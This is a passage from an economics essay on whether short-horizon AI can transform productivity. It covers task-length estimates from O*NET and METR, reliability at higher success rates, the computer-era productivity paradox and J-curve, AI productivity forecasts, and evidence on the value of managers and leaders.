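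A team at a research hackathon tried to measure how much "sequential coherence" all remote work in the United States requires, meaning the ability to keep up the quality of one's work over a long series of steps. No data on this existed, so they used task length as a stand-in. They took the tasks that people could do remotely from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate how long a person would need for each one, excluding waiting time. To calibrate these estimates, the team estimated the length of about a hundred tasks by hand and adjusted the model and the prompt until the two sets of answers roughly agreed.

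About 80% of the tasks took eight hours or less. Few took more than a week, and only a handful took more than six months. The team concluded that coherence would not hold back automation for long, and that by 2030 AI would be coherent enough for almost any remote job. They noted that AI might still lack other abilities.

The estimates are rough. For most tasks the model gave a range whose upper end was up to ten times the lower end, and for "conduct research and publish the findings" the range was 40 hours to a year. But GDPval's professionals put three quarters of their tasks at eight hours or less, close to the hackathon result. So most office tasks, by number, probably take a day or less.

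Short tasks' share of working time is much less certain. In METR's sample, three quarters of the tasks take under 1.3 hours, but tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the time. In a real job, short tasks also recur. A clerk may check 50 forms a day and rewrite the office procedures once a year. The hackathon team estimated how long each task takes but not how often people do it. They valued automating 80% of tasks in five large occupation groups at $3.72 trillion, which assumes that short tasks account for 80% of the pay.

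All these figures measure working time, not the feedback horizon. They exclude waiting time, which makes sense for measuring effort but leaves out much of what makes long-horizon work slow. The pump company's three-year clinical trial might contain a few months of labour, split into hundreds of visits, forms and phone calls that each take under an hour. Even if the 80% figure is right, short-horizon AI could probably do less than 80% of the tasks, because the O*NET list seems likely to contain more short decisions with slow results, such as hiring, than long tasks that can be checked instantly.

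### A slope instead of a cut-off

Tadepalli's second step assumes a sharp boundary, with AI doing every task up to h and none beyond it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found no such boundary in ordinary office work. They took 6,648 O*NET tasks for which a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time, and wrote 12,078 examples of them. They gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

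The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and they beat the average worker 27% of the time. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, from a fitted 68% for tasks that take a person ten minutes to 63% for one hour, 57% for eight hours and 53% for 40 hours. In about half of the job families, length made no statistically detectable difference. The decline is about four times as steep on METR's tasks. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, it would succeed on about 34% of tasks ten times as long under METR's slope, and 53% under the slope for office work.

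Because the curve is so flat, the time horizon depends almost entirely on the success rate chosen. The average model in the survey had a horizon of roughly 100 hours at 50% success, three hours at 60% and four minutes at 70%. AI does part of the work at every length, so none of these horizons separates work it can do from work it can't. Newer models do better on short and long tasks by about the same amount. The share of work automated then depends on whether a firm can tell good answers from bad ones without redoing the work. If it can't, AI with a 60% success rate may automate very little.

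The slope may look flatter than it really is. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information into the prompt and limited answers to 700 words, even for tasks that take a person a week. Most answers stayed well below the limit, but fitting a week's project into this format leaves out much of the work that makes it long, such as finding information, handling files and dealing with other people. Workers also reported task lengths from memory, and errors in those reports would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that such errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap with METR.

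For long-horizon work, the larger problem is that the raters judged each answer by reading it. Management tasks scored 56%, not far below the average, but a staffing plan can look fine to an experienced manager and still fail over the following year. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI can write acceptable plans, but only weak evidence of how they would turn out.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. They found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason to expect the present pattern to hold for tasks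 longer than those METR has tested. Tadepalli's formula gives every doubling of the horizon the same effect, so it would be wrong wherever difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length.

### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

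p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the horizon at 50%. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Turning it round gives the longest task the AI can do at a required success rate p, which is t = h × log₂(1/p).

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length if h is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 7.4% | 71 minutes |
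| 99% | 1.4% | 14 minutes |

METR's 80% horizons partly test this model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 15. For later AI systems, its predictions are too high. It predicts 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and METR found 20. For GPT-5, METR's figures are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo 2025), while the model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. If the same pattern holds at a 16-hour horizon, the 99% figure would be even lower than 14 minutes. METR has not measured 99% horizons because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

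Failures also mostly cluster in particular tasks, rather than occurring at random as the model assumes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across models. When an AI tried a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if failures were independent.

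Because of this clustering, a firm that learns which tasks the AI always gets right can hand those over completely, even if the average success rate is only 50%. But trying again doesn't help with the tasks the AI always gets wrong.

How much reliability a firm needs depends on how soon it would notice a mistake. If a test catches a faulty program within a minute, 50% reliability may be enough, because the AI can fix the fault or try something else. If the pump company's AI answers 1,000 patients a day with 99% accuracy, ten of them get a wrong answer, and some may act on it before anyone notices. High reliability matters most where feedback is slow, and METR's automatically scored tasks include little such work.

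### Why one-hour tasks still need people

By 2025 the best models had horizons of about an hour, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined this puzzle in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* Reliability is part of the explanation, because a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of less than a minute at 99%, using either Ord's formula or an extension of METR's curve.

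METR's tests also cover a narrow range of work, mostly software, and other tasks can give very different horizons. A similar analysis of chess would have given early-1990s computers horizons of hours or days. On a 2025 test of simple computer use, where people typically needed under two minutes per task, the best AI system completed just over 40% of tasks. In METR's follow-up work, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in programming would be about three to eight minutes in an office application.

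Much of what a worker needs to know is also missing from the prompt. Epoch AI's author went through a set of real emails to see what had stopped AI from answering them. To reply to a job enquiry, AI would have to know whether the author wanted the job and when they were free. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what the two people had said, which nobody had written down. METR's tasks are designed to avoid this problem, and people attempt them with no prior knowledge of the project. A two-hour METR task is therefore work that a new hire could do in two hours, while someone who has been in the job for years may spend two hours on work that no newcomer could do at all.

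Finally, the tasks in a job depend on one another. Answering an email may take ten minutes, but the reply draws on last week's meeting and commits the sender to a task next month. An AI could take over the writing only if the firm recorded its meetings, gave the AI access to its calendars and decided who may see what. Those changes cost money and raise privacy problems, so a firm may reasonably leave a ten-minute task with the person who already knows the background.

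Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports the same kind of test on three pieces of its author's own work. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of the results were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about 40 comments it still had so many small errors that the author preferred to start again. The third task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes the author about two hours and almost no thought. One AI agent struggled to copy and paste, and another invented the footnotes. Better models would probably not have ended the author's job, because the work would have shifted to other tasks. For instance, if AI could write good interview questions in advance, the interviewer would still have to think of follow-up questions during the conversation.

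Models have improved greatly since then, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on Epoch's own work in November 2026 and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. METR's tests that month included some work that depends on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

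The investor Ramez Naam has estimated horizons for real work from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam's estimates for 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. A 16-minute horizon would cover fewer than half of the tasks in METR's sample and well under a quarter of the hours, whereas the work-week horizon covered 96% of the hours under Tadepalli's formula. Most of that gap comes from the kind of work tested and the success rate required, and a better estimate of k would do little to close it.

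## What computers and early AI did to productivity

From the 1950s onwards, businesses gave computers a large body of short tasks that a clerk could check within minutes, such as updating payrolls, ledgers, airline reservations and stock records. For decades, economists could find little effect on productivity. In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the *productivity paradox*.

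### The upturn of 1995 to 2004

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The first four US growth rates below come from Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016). The last two come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which measures growth over business cycles, so the 2007–2019 row shares the years 2008 to 2015 with the row above it.

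| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| 1974–1994 | 1.6% | 44 years |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 years |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |

When Solow wrote, computers had been spreading for three decades, and productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s. Growth then rose by 1.2 percentage points for ten years before falling back, which left output per hour about 12% above its earlier path. The boom looks stronger over a narrower period. Sprague (2021), in *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, puts growth at 3.3% a year from 1998 to 2005. Either way, the boom looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over a decade, and growth never came near the 20–30% a year that Cotra's standard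 requires.

Computers clearly contributed to the productivity surge of the late 1990s. Holman, Joyeux and Kask (2008) found in *Labor productivity trends since 2000, by sector and industry* that rapid output growth in industries that made, sold or heavily used information technology led the surge. Between 2000 and 2005, much of the improvement in productivity came instead from firms cutting labour hours.

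Sprague splits productivity growth into the effects of more equipment per hour, a more skilled workforce, and total factor productivity. Extra equipment added 1.3 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2005, when firms were investing heavily in computers, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 points in earlier postwar periods. From 2005 to 2018 it added 0.7 points a year. Total factor productivity growth fell even more, to less than a quarter of its 1997 to 2005 pace, and this accounts for 65% of the slowdown in productivity growth. Nobody has fully explained the slowdown. The 2008 financial crisis made it worse but can't have started it, because productivity growth had already fallen every year from 2002 to 2006.

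### Why the gains came late

Part of the paradox may come from how output is measured. A bank that installs cash machines lets its customers withdraw money at midnight, but its official output may not rise. Zvi Griliches, an economist who specialised in measurement, pointed out in 1994 that more than three quarters of computer investment had gone into industries such as finance, where output is especially hard to measure.

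But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the errors grew, and later evidence suggests they shrank. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that errors in measuring computer hardware distorted productivity more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, because the United States later made less of the hardware itself. Correcting those errors makes the boom bigger and the slowdown after it steeper. Free online services don't explain the slowdown either. Syverson calculated that if the boom had continued, GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015, or $9,200 per person, and published estimates of the internet's value to its users fell far short of that. Productivity also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it slowed no more in those that used or made a lot of information technology.

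A simpler explanation for the years before 1995 is that businesses still had few computers compared with everything else they owned. A type of equipment adds to growth by roughly its share of income multiplied by the growth in its quantity. If 1% of all income comes from computers and their quantity grows by 20% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, made this kind of calculation in 1994 and found that computers were about 2% of the business capital stock, too little to expect a large effect.

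A small sector can still matter to national growth if it improves fast enough. An industry analysis published by the Cato Institute found that the industries producing information technology made up only 2.5% of output over the postwar period, yet accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. If a sector of that size improves by 20% a year, it adds half a percentage point to national growth. Growth since the 1970s would therefore have been even weaker without computing. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors likewise kept growth from slowing over the past 150 years, rather than speeding it up.

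The economic historian Paul David gave another reason for the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove each machine by belt. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little more than fuel. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor. A factory could then spread over a single storey, place its machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. This often required a new building, and owners had little reason to put one up until the old one wore out. David attributed about half of the acceleration in the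 1920s to the spread of these motors.

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found a similar delay with computers at 527 large American firms, which they followed from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, additional computers raised a firm's output by about as much as they cost. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed this to firms retraining staff, changing who made which decisions and redesigning their processes in the meantime. The larger gain is therefore a return on those changes as well as on the computers. It may also partly reflect good management, since well-run firms probably bought more computers.

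### The productivity J-curve

If firms spend years reorganising, official figures may understate productivity at first and overstate its growth later. Suppose 50 of the pump company's 500 employees spend a year rewriting procedures, cleaning up records and training colleagues for a new computer system. Output falls by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%, although the company has built something valuable. The next year everyone returns to their usual work, and the system lifts output to 15% above where it started. Measured productivity rises from 90% to 115% of its original level, an increase of 28%. Some of this increase is recovery from the year before, and some is the return on an investment that the statistics left out.

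*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this for a whole economy. The error in measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Official figures understate growth as long as hidden investment grows faster than measured output. If hidden investment equals 5% of output and grows 30 percentage points a year faster than everything else, the figures miss about 1.5 points of growth. Later the investment levels off, but the procedures and skills it paid for keep adding to output, and the figures attribute that output to productivity.

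Counting the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. If that gap had opened over 30 years, the statistics would have missed about half a percentage point of growth a year. The researchers infer the hidden investment from how far firms' stock-market values exceed the value of the equipment on their books. Share prices also reflect market power and investors' optimism, so the estimate could easily be too high. The theory is also hard to test early on, because productivity is weak in the first few years whether a firm is building something useful or wasting its money.

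The small number of computers and the slow reorganisation of firms explain the slow productivity growth before 1995 fairly well, but not the fall in growth after 2004, when computers were widespread and many firms had used them for decades.

### Why computers earn a smaller share of income

A phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a person could have carried in a pocket in the early 1970s, according to Jones. Yet computers' share of US value added has never exceeded a few per cent, and it has fallen since about 2000. Jones attributes this to weak links. The price of computing fell so fast that its total value shrank relative to the rest of the economy, even as its quantity soared.

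The arithmetic depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Relative to everything else, the amount of an input that firms use changes in proportion to price^(−σ), and what they spend on it changes in proportion to price^(1−σ). Suppose the price of computing falls by 99%:

| σ | Quantity used | Spending on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | a tenth |
| 1 | 100 times as much | unchanged |
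| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times as much |

A falling share therefore suggests a σ below 1. It also helps explain how a boom can fade, because computing adds to growth in proportion to its share of income. As the share shrinks, each doubling of computing power adds less. In the 1990s firms were still finding major new uses for computers, such as online shops and company-wide inventory systems, which probably kept the share up while prices fell. Once fewer new uses arrived, cheaper computing mostly added to a supply that was already plentiful.

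This is not proof, because the share would also fall if firms slowed their buying after the dot-com crash. The income that stopped going to computers did not necessarily go to workers either, since a weak link can be land, a patent or a well-known brand as well as a person. Labour's share of nonfarm business output was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports as the lowest since its series began in 1947.

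### Official figures in the AI years

US productivity is growing at about its usual pace. In the nonfarm business sector, it rose by 2.1% in 2025 and by the same amount over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The average since 1947 is also 2.1%. Growth is faster than the 1.5% of 2007–2019, but AI does not explain the timing well, because productivity growth in the slightly broader business sector slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025 while businesses were using more AI.

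Productivity growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single quarter to show AI's effect. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated that last figure at 0.3%, and the revision of half a percentage point is larger than some forecasts of AI's entire yearly effect. The latest figure is 3.6%, for the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

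Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the latest quarter. AI mostly does office work, so one would expect it to help manufacturing less than other industries. But manufacturing productivity had already stalled before the pandemic, growing by 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019, so the recent weakness need not have anything to do with AI.

Britain's figures are no clearer. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that output per hour rose by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, with output up 2.0% and hours down 0.5%. Output per hour has risen 8.8% since 2019, a little over 1% a year. Britain's statistics office has also just changed how it counts hours, and the new method shows faster productivity growth than the old one. AI could be having an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point in either country without anyone being able to detect it.

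### What workers and firms report

Studies of particular jobs find effects that national statistics would miss. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI system that suggested replies. Agents solved about 15% more problems an hour with it. The least experienced agents improved by around 30%, while the most experienced barely improved. Cotra expected short-horizon AI to do this kind of work well.

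Across a wider range of jobs, the gains are smaller. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, and matched their answers to official records. Users said AI saved them about 3% of their working time. The effects on pay and hours were close to zero. If half of all workers saved 3% of their time and used all of it to produce more, national productivity would rise once, by about 1.5%.

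Workers' own reports can also be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, AI tools made them 19% slower, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speedup, but some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable.

Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

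In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used census data on American manufacturers and found that, as the J-curve predicts, adopting AI lowered productivity at first, especially in older firms. Some early adopters later grew faster than their competitors. Most of these firms used the industrial AI of the late 2010s, such as systems that inspect parts or predict breakdowns, so the findings may be a poor guide to how long an office would take to adapt to a chatbot.

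### Acemoglu's forecast and later estimates

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add at most 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years. The calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
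3. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs on such tasks by 27%. Because labour is only a little over half of total cost, the overall saving is 14.4%.
4. 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

Acemoglu then lowered the forecast to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments had tested tasks that AI can learn easily and whose results are easy to judge. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success, so AI would learn them less well. This resembles the distinction between short and long feedback horizons, though Acemoglu's "hard" tasks include some whose results come quickly but are hard to score.

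Allowing for extra investment, the forecast is a gain of roughly 0.1% a year in GDP. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* compares this with a forecast of about 1.5% a year from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The Goldman Sachs figure is about 15 times as large, but both are far below Cotra's standard.

Later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's inputs were too low. By early 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its model Claude, had found that people had used it for at least a quarter of the tasks in about half of all occupations. Using AI for a task does not necessarily save money, but 4.6% now looks like a low share of tasks for ten years out. If AI affected half of all tasks and Acemoglu's other numbers stayed the same, the gain would be 7.2% over the decade, or about 0.7% a year. The executives' expectation of 1.4% in three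 years, about 0.5% a year, is also well above Acemoglu's forecast.

In late 2025 Anthropic made its own estimate with much the same method. It had Claude examine 100,000 conversations and judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. Claude's answers implied time savings of about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted the models of that time over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year.

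Anthropic reduced this figure substantially in January 2026. After allowing for tasks at which Claude seemed to fail, it estimated a gain of about 1.2 points a year based on chatbot conversations and about 1.0 based on work that businesses send to Claude automatically. The estimate fell below one point when Anthropic also treated tasks as complements (σ = 0.5), meaning that the tasks AI speeds up least limit the gain from the rest.

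Even the reduced figure may be too high for the models it covers. Claude judged its own success from the conversation, so a marketing plan counted as a success if it looked good when the chat ended. The estimate also leaves out the time people later spent checking or correcting the work. But it assumes that models never improve, and they have improved a good deal since. A gain of about one point a year would be similar in size to the gain from the computer boom. The official figures so far neither rule out such a gain over the coming decade nor show that Acemoglu was wrong about the total.

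### How far the comparison holds

Computers could take over only work that a programmer could reduce to explicit rules. Programmers could write a rule for every kind of overtime in a payroll program, but not the rules for calming an angry customer. AI learns such work from examples, so it could automate a far larger share of work than computers did, with a level effect far larger than 12%. But rule-following programs were easier to trust after testing. Once the pump company had tested its payroll software, it could trust the next 10,000 payslips in a way that it could not trust 10,000 letters from an AI.

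AI may also shorten the delay. It runs on computers that firms already own, so an office can start using it without waiting for a building to wear out. It can also do part of the reorganising by converting old records, documenting procedures, connecting programs and writing training material. If AI did 80% of the work that occupied those 50 employees during the pump company's year of preparation, output would dip by 2% instead of 10%. The hidden investment behind the J-curve would then be smaller, and the gains could arrive years sooner.

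Some earlier forms of AI nevertheless followed the slow pattern. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop, counting from a 2005 desert race for robot vehicles. Jones also cites radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. They do much besides reading scans, and when a machine speeds up one part of a job, the other parts can become more valuable.

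Short-horizon AI may help least with the hardest part of reorganising, which is knowing what new arrangement will work. Factory owners in 1900 could hire builders and buy motors, but few knew which layout would work or whether it would repay the cost of abandoning a usable building. The pump company faces the same difficulty if it considers merging customer support with engineering so that complaints reach designers sooner. AI could draft the plan, move the records and rewrite the job descriptions in a week. But the company would have to merge the departments without knowing whether this would lead to better pumps, and would find out only after its next product had reached patients.

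## What management and strategy are worth

Short-horizon AI would leave people with decisions whose results take years to appear, such as whether to merge the pump company's two departments. It is hard to measure how much output depends on such decisions, because well-run firms differ from badly run ones in many other ways. Economists have therefore looked for cases where chance or an experiment changed who ran a firm or how they ran it. They often find large effects, but mostly for work with much quicker feedback than strategy.

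The results of routine management, such as scheduling repairs and tracking stock, appear within days or weeks. Hiring, teaching and motivating people can take anywhere from a day to several years to judge. Strategy, such as choosing which products to develop, takes years to judge, and it is the only one of these kinds of work that is clearly beyond short-horizon AI.

### Routine management

The clearest evidence on routine management comes from cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010), in *Does Management Matter*, offered free consulting to 66 firms with 100 to 1,000 employees, and 17 agreed to commit a day of senior managers' time each week. Accenture consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at the firms' 20 plants, then four months helping to fix them at a randomly chosen subset, while the other plants served as controls. The new practices covered quality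 control, stock, machine maintenance and staff incentives, and had been standard in Europe, Japan and the United States for decades.

The 2013 version of *Does Management Matter* reports that productivity rose by 17% in the first year at firms where consultants helped improve management practices, and that within three years these firms had opened more plants. The practices required almost no new equipment, and the firms had not adopted them earlier mainly because they lacked the information. An AI adviser could supply it, and managers can see within weeks whether defects or stocks have fallen. Short-horizon AI could therefore probably deliver much of this gain. The experiment did not test strategy, because the consultants did not change staffing levels, investment or the range of products.

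Lack of information was only one obstacle. Some directors kept putting off changes they said they wanted, and others argued about whether the changes would be profitable. The owners also feared that outsiders would steal, so they let only relatives hold senior posts. As a result, the number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than anything else did, and better advice would not have removed that limit on growth.

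Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last* (2020). The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the new practices but still used significantly more than the control plants did. The practices had often spread to other plants in the same firm but rarely to other firms. Managers leaving and directors having too little time were among the most common explanations for dropping practices. AI that kept the records and scheduled the repairs could continue doing so after a manager left, so it might make such gains last longer.

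These firms started from a low base. The World Management Survey interviews factory managers by telephone and scores each firm from 1 to 5 on how it monitors work, sets targets and rewards people. Bloom and colleagues report an average of 3.33 for American firms and 2.65 for Indian ones, with Brazil and China close to India. Firms with higher scores tend to be more productive and profitable, and to grow faster. The Indian experiment suggests that better management causes some of this correlation, though successful firms can also afford better managers. American firms already use more of these practices and would presumably gain less than 17%. Even a 17% gain at every firm in the world would be a one-time increase, and far too small to be transformative.

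### Teaching and motivating workers

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) measured how much front-line supervisors add to workers' output at a large service company. Computers recorded the hourly output of 23,878 workers under 1,940 supervisors between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed supervisors three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare the same person's output under different supervisors.

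In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear and colleagues studied workers who completed an average of 10.3 transactions an hour. Each worker completed about 1.3 more per hour under a boss from the top 10% than under one from the bottom 10%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper. A typical team had nine workers, so replacing the worse boss with the better one raised output by more than adding another worker would have. The researchers also estimated that the average boss added 1.75 times as much output as the average worker, which roughly matched the difference in their pay.

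These bosses mainly taught and motivated workers, rather than hiring them or assigning tasks. The company could see the bosses' effect in each day's figures, and only about a quarter of it remained a year after a worker had moved to another boss. AI can already do some of this teaching. The system that suggested replies to customer-support agents raised their output by about 15%, slightly more than the 13% gap between the best and worst of these bosses. If AI handled the transactions itself, the bosses would also have no team to motivate.

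Hiring is harder to hand over to AI, except in jobs like this one, where daily records soon show whether a new worker performs well.

### Chief executives

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) looked for the influence of top managers by following about 500 who moved between large American firms and spent at least three years at each of two. If a manager bought many companies at both firms, the habit may have been the manager's rather than either firm's. Including managers' identities in the statistical model raised the share of variation in firms' acquisitions that it explained from 25% to 36%, and the share for return on assets (profit relative to what a firm owns) from 72% to 77%.

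This is weak evidence that managers cause the differences. Firms do not choose managers at random, and a board that already wants to expand may hire someone known for buying companies. Bertrand and Schoar do not present their results as causal. The pattern also may not be real. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to repeat the analysis in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and mostly found weaker effects. When they assigned managers to firms at random in the data, the results were generally just as strong as with the real assignments.

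Deaths and illnesses of chief executives are a better test, because boards don't choose when they happen. *Do CEOs Matter* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2007) studied 1,015 deaths of chief executives in Denmark between 1992 and 2003. After a chief executive died, the firm's operating return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to other firms in the same industry. The average return was about 8%, so this was roughly a fifth of profits. When a close relative of the chief executive died, the return fell by 0.7 points. Deaths of board members had no clear effect.

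Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in a later paper also called *Do CEOs Matter*, studied chief executives' hospital stays at 12,753 Danish firms. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. Time off work is much longer than the stay itself. Employees who spend four to six days in hospital are absent for 39 days that year, compared with seven for those who don't go to hospital. Stays by other senior managers had about half the effect. The result held when the researchers counted only illnesses that stress does not cause, which is evidence against the possibility that failing firms were making their chief executives ill.

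These losses are large, but they come too soon to measure the value of strategy. While a chief executive is away for a month, contracts may go unsigned and disputes unsettled, but the strategy chosen two years earlier is still in place. The gap in profits after the deaths had disappeared by the third year, presumably because a successor had settled in. If the firms had mainly lost good long-range judgment, the gap should have lasted longer or grown. The Danish studies may still miss some of the damage, because firms invested less after their chief executives went into hospital, and a missed investment may reduce profits many years later.

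### National leaders

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, applied the same idea to whole countries. They studied 57 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, either of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations, which may be a response to a country's economic troubles. For each death, they compared growth in the years before and after, and checked whether the change was larger than that country's usual fluctuations.

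Growth often changed after a leader died. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would leave an economy 16% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to restrain the leader, but not in democracies. Democratic institutions may limit what one person can do, or democracies may tend to replace a leader with someone similar, in which case a death would change little even if leaders mattered a great deal.

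This is the strongest evidence here that leaders' decisions can affect output for years, although some of the effect may come from decisions with quicker results. For instance, monetary policy changed noticeably after leaders died, and it can affect inflation within a year or two. An extra 1.5 points of growth is far below Cotra's standard, so replacing average leaders with good ones would not by itself transform an economy.

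### Large effects from small shares of work

A good manager can have a large effect even if management is a very small part of the work. The table compares two firms in the task model, with σ at 0.5 and one unit of every task at the start. Under the table's assumptions, AI eventually does everything except management, in unlimited amounts, and the workers it replaces can't become managers.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
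|---|---|---|
| Management's share of the work | 10% | 1% |
| What a bad manager achieves, compared with an ordinary one | a half | a tenth |
| Gain today from replacing a bad manager with an ordinary one | 10% | 9% |
| Output with unlimited AI and an ordinary manager (today = 1) | 10 | 100 |
| Output with unlimited AI and a bad manager | 5 | 10 |

An economist who studied today's managers would find almost the same effect in both firms. But with ordinary managers, AI could raise output ten times as much in firm B as in firm A. To predict how much human management would limit growth, we need to know its share of the work, and none of these studies measures that share for strategy. According to Lazear and colleagues, American manufacturing had about one front-line supervisor for every ten other workers in 2010, and retail had slightly more. But supervisors get quick feedback on much of their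 work, so strategy's share is probably far smaller.

The example also suggests that good management would be worth more once AI did everything else. A bad manager reduces firm A's output by about 9% today, but would reduce it by half with unlimited AI. The measured effects of today's managers could therefore greatly understate how much management would matter later.

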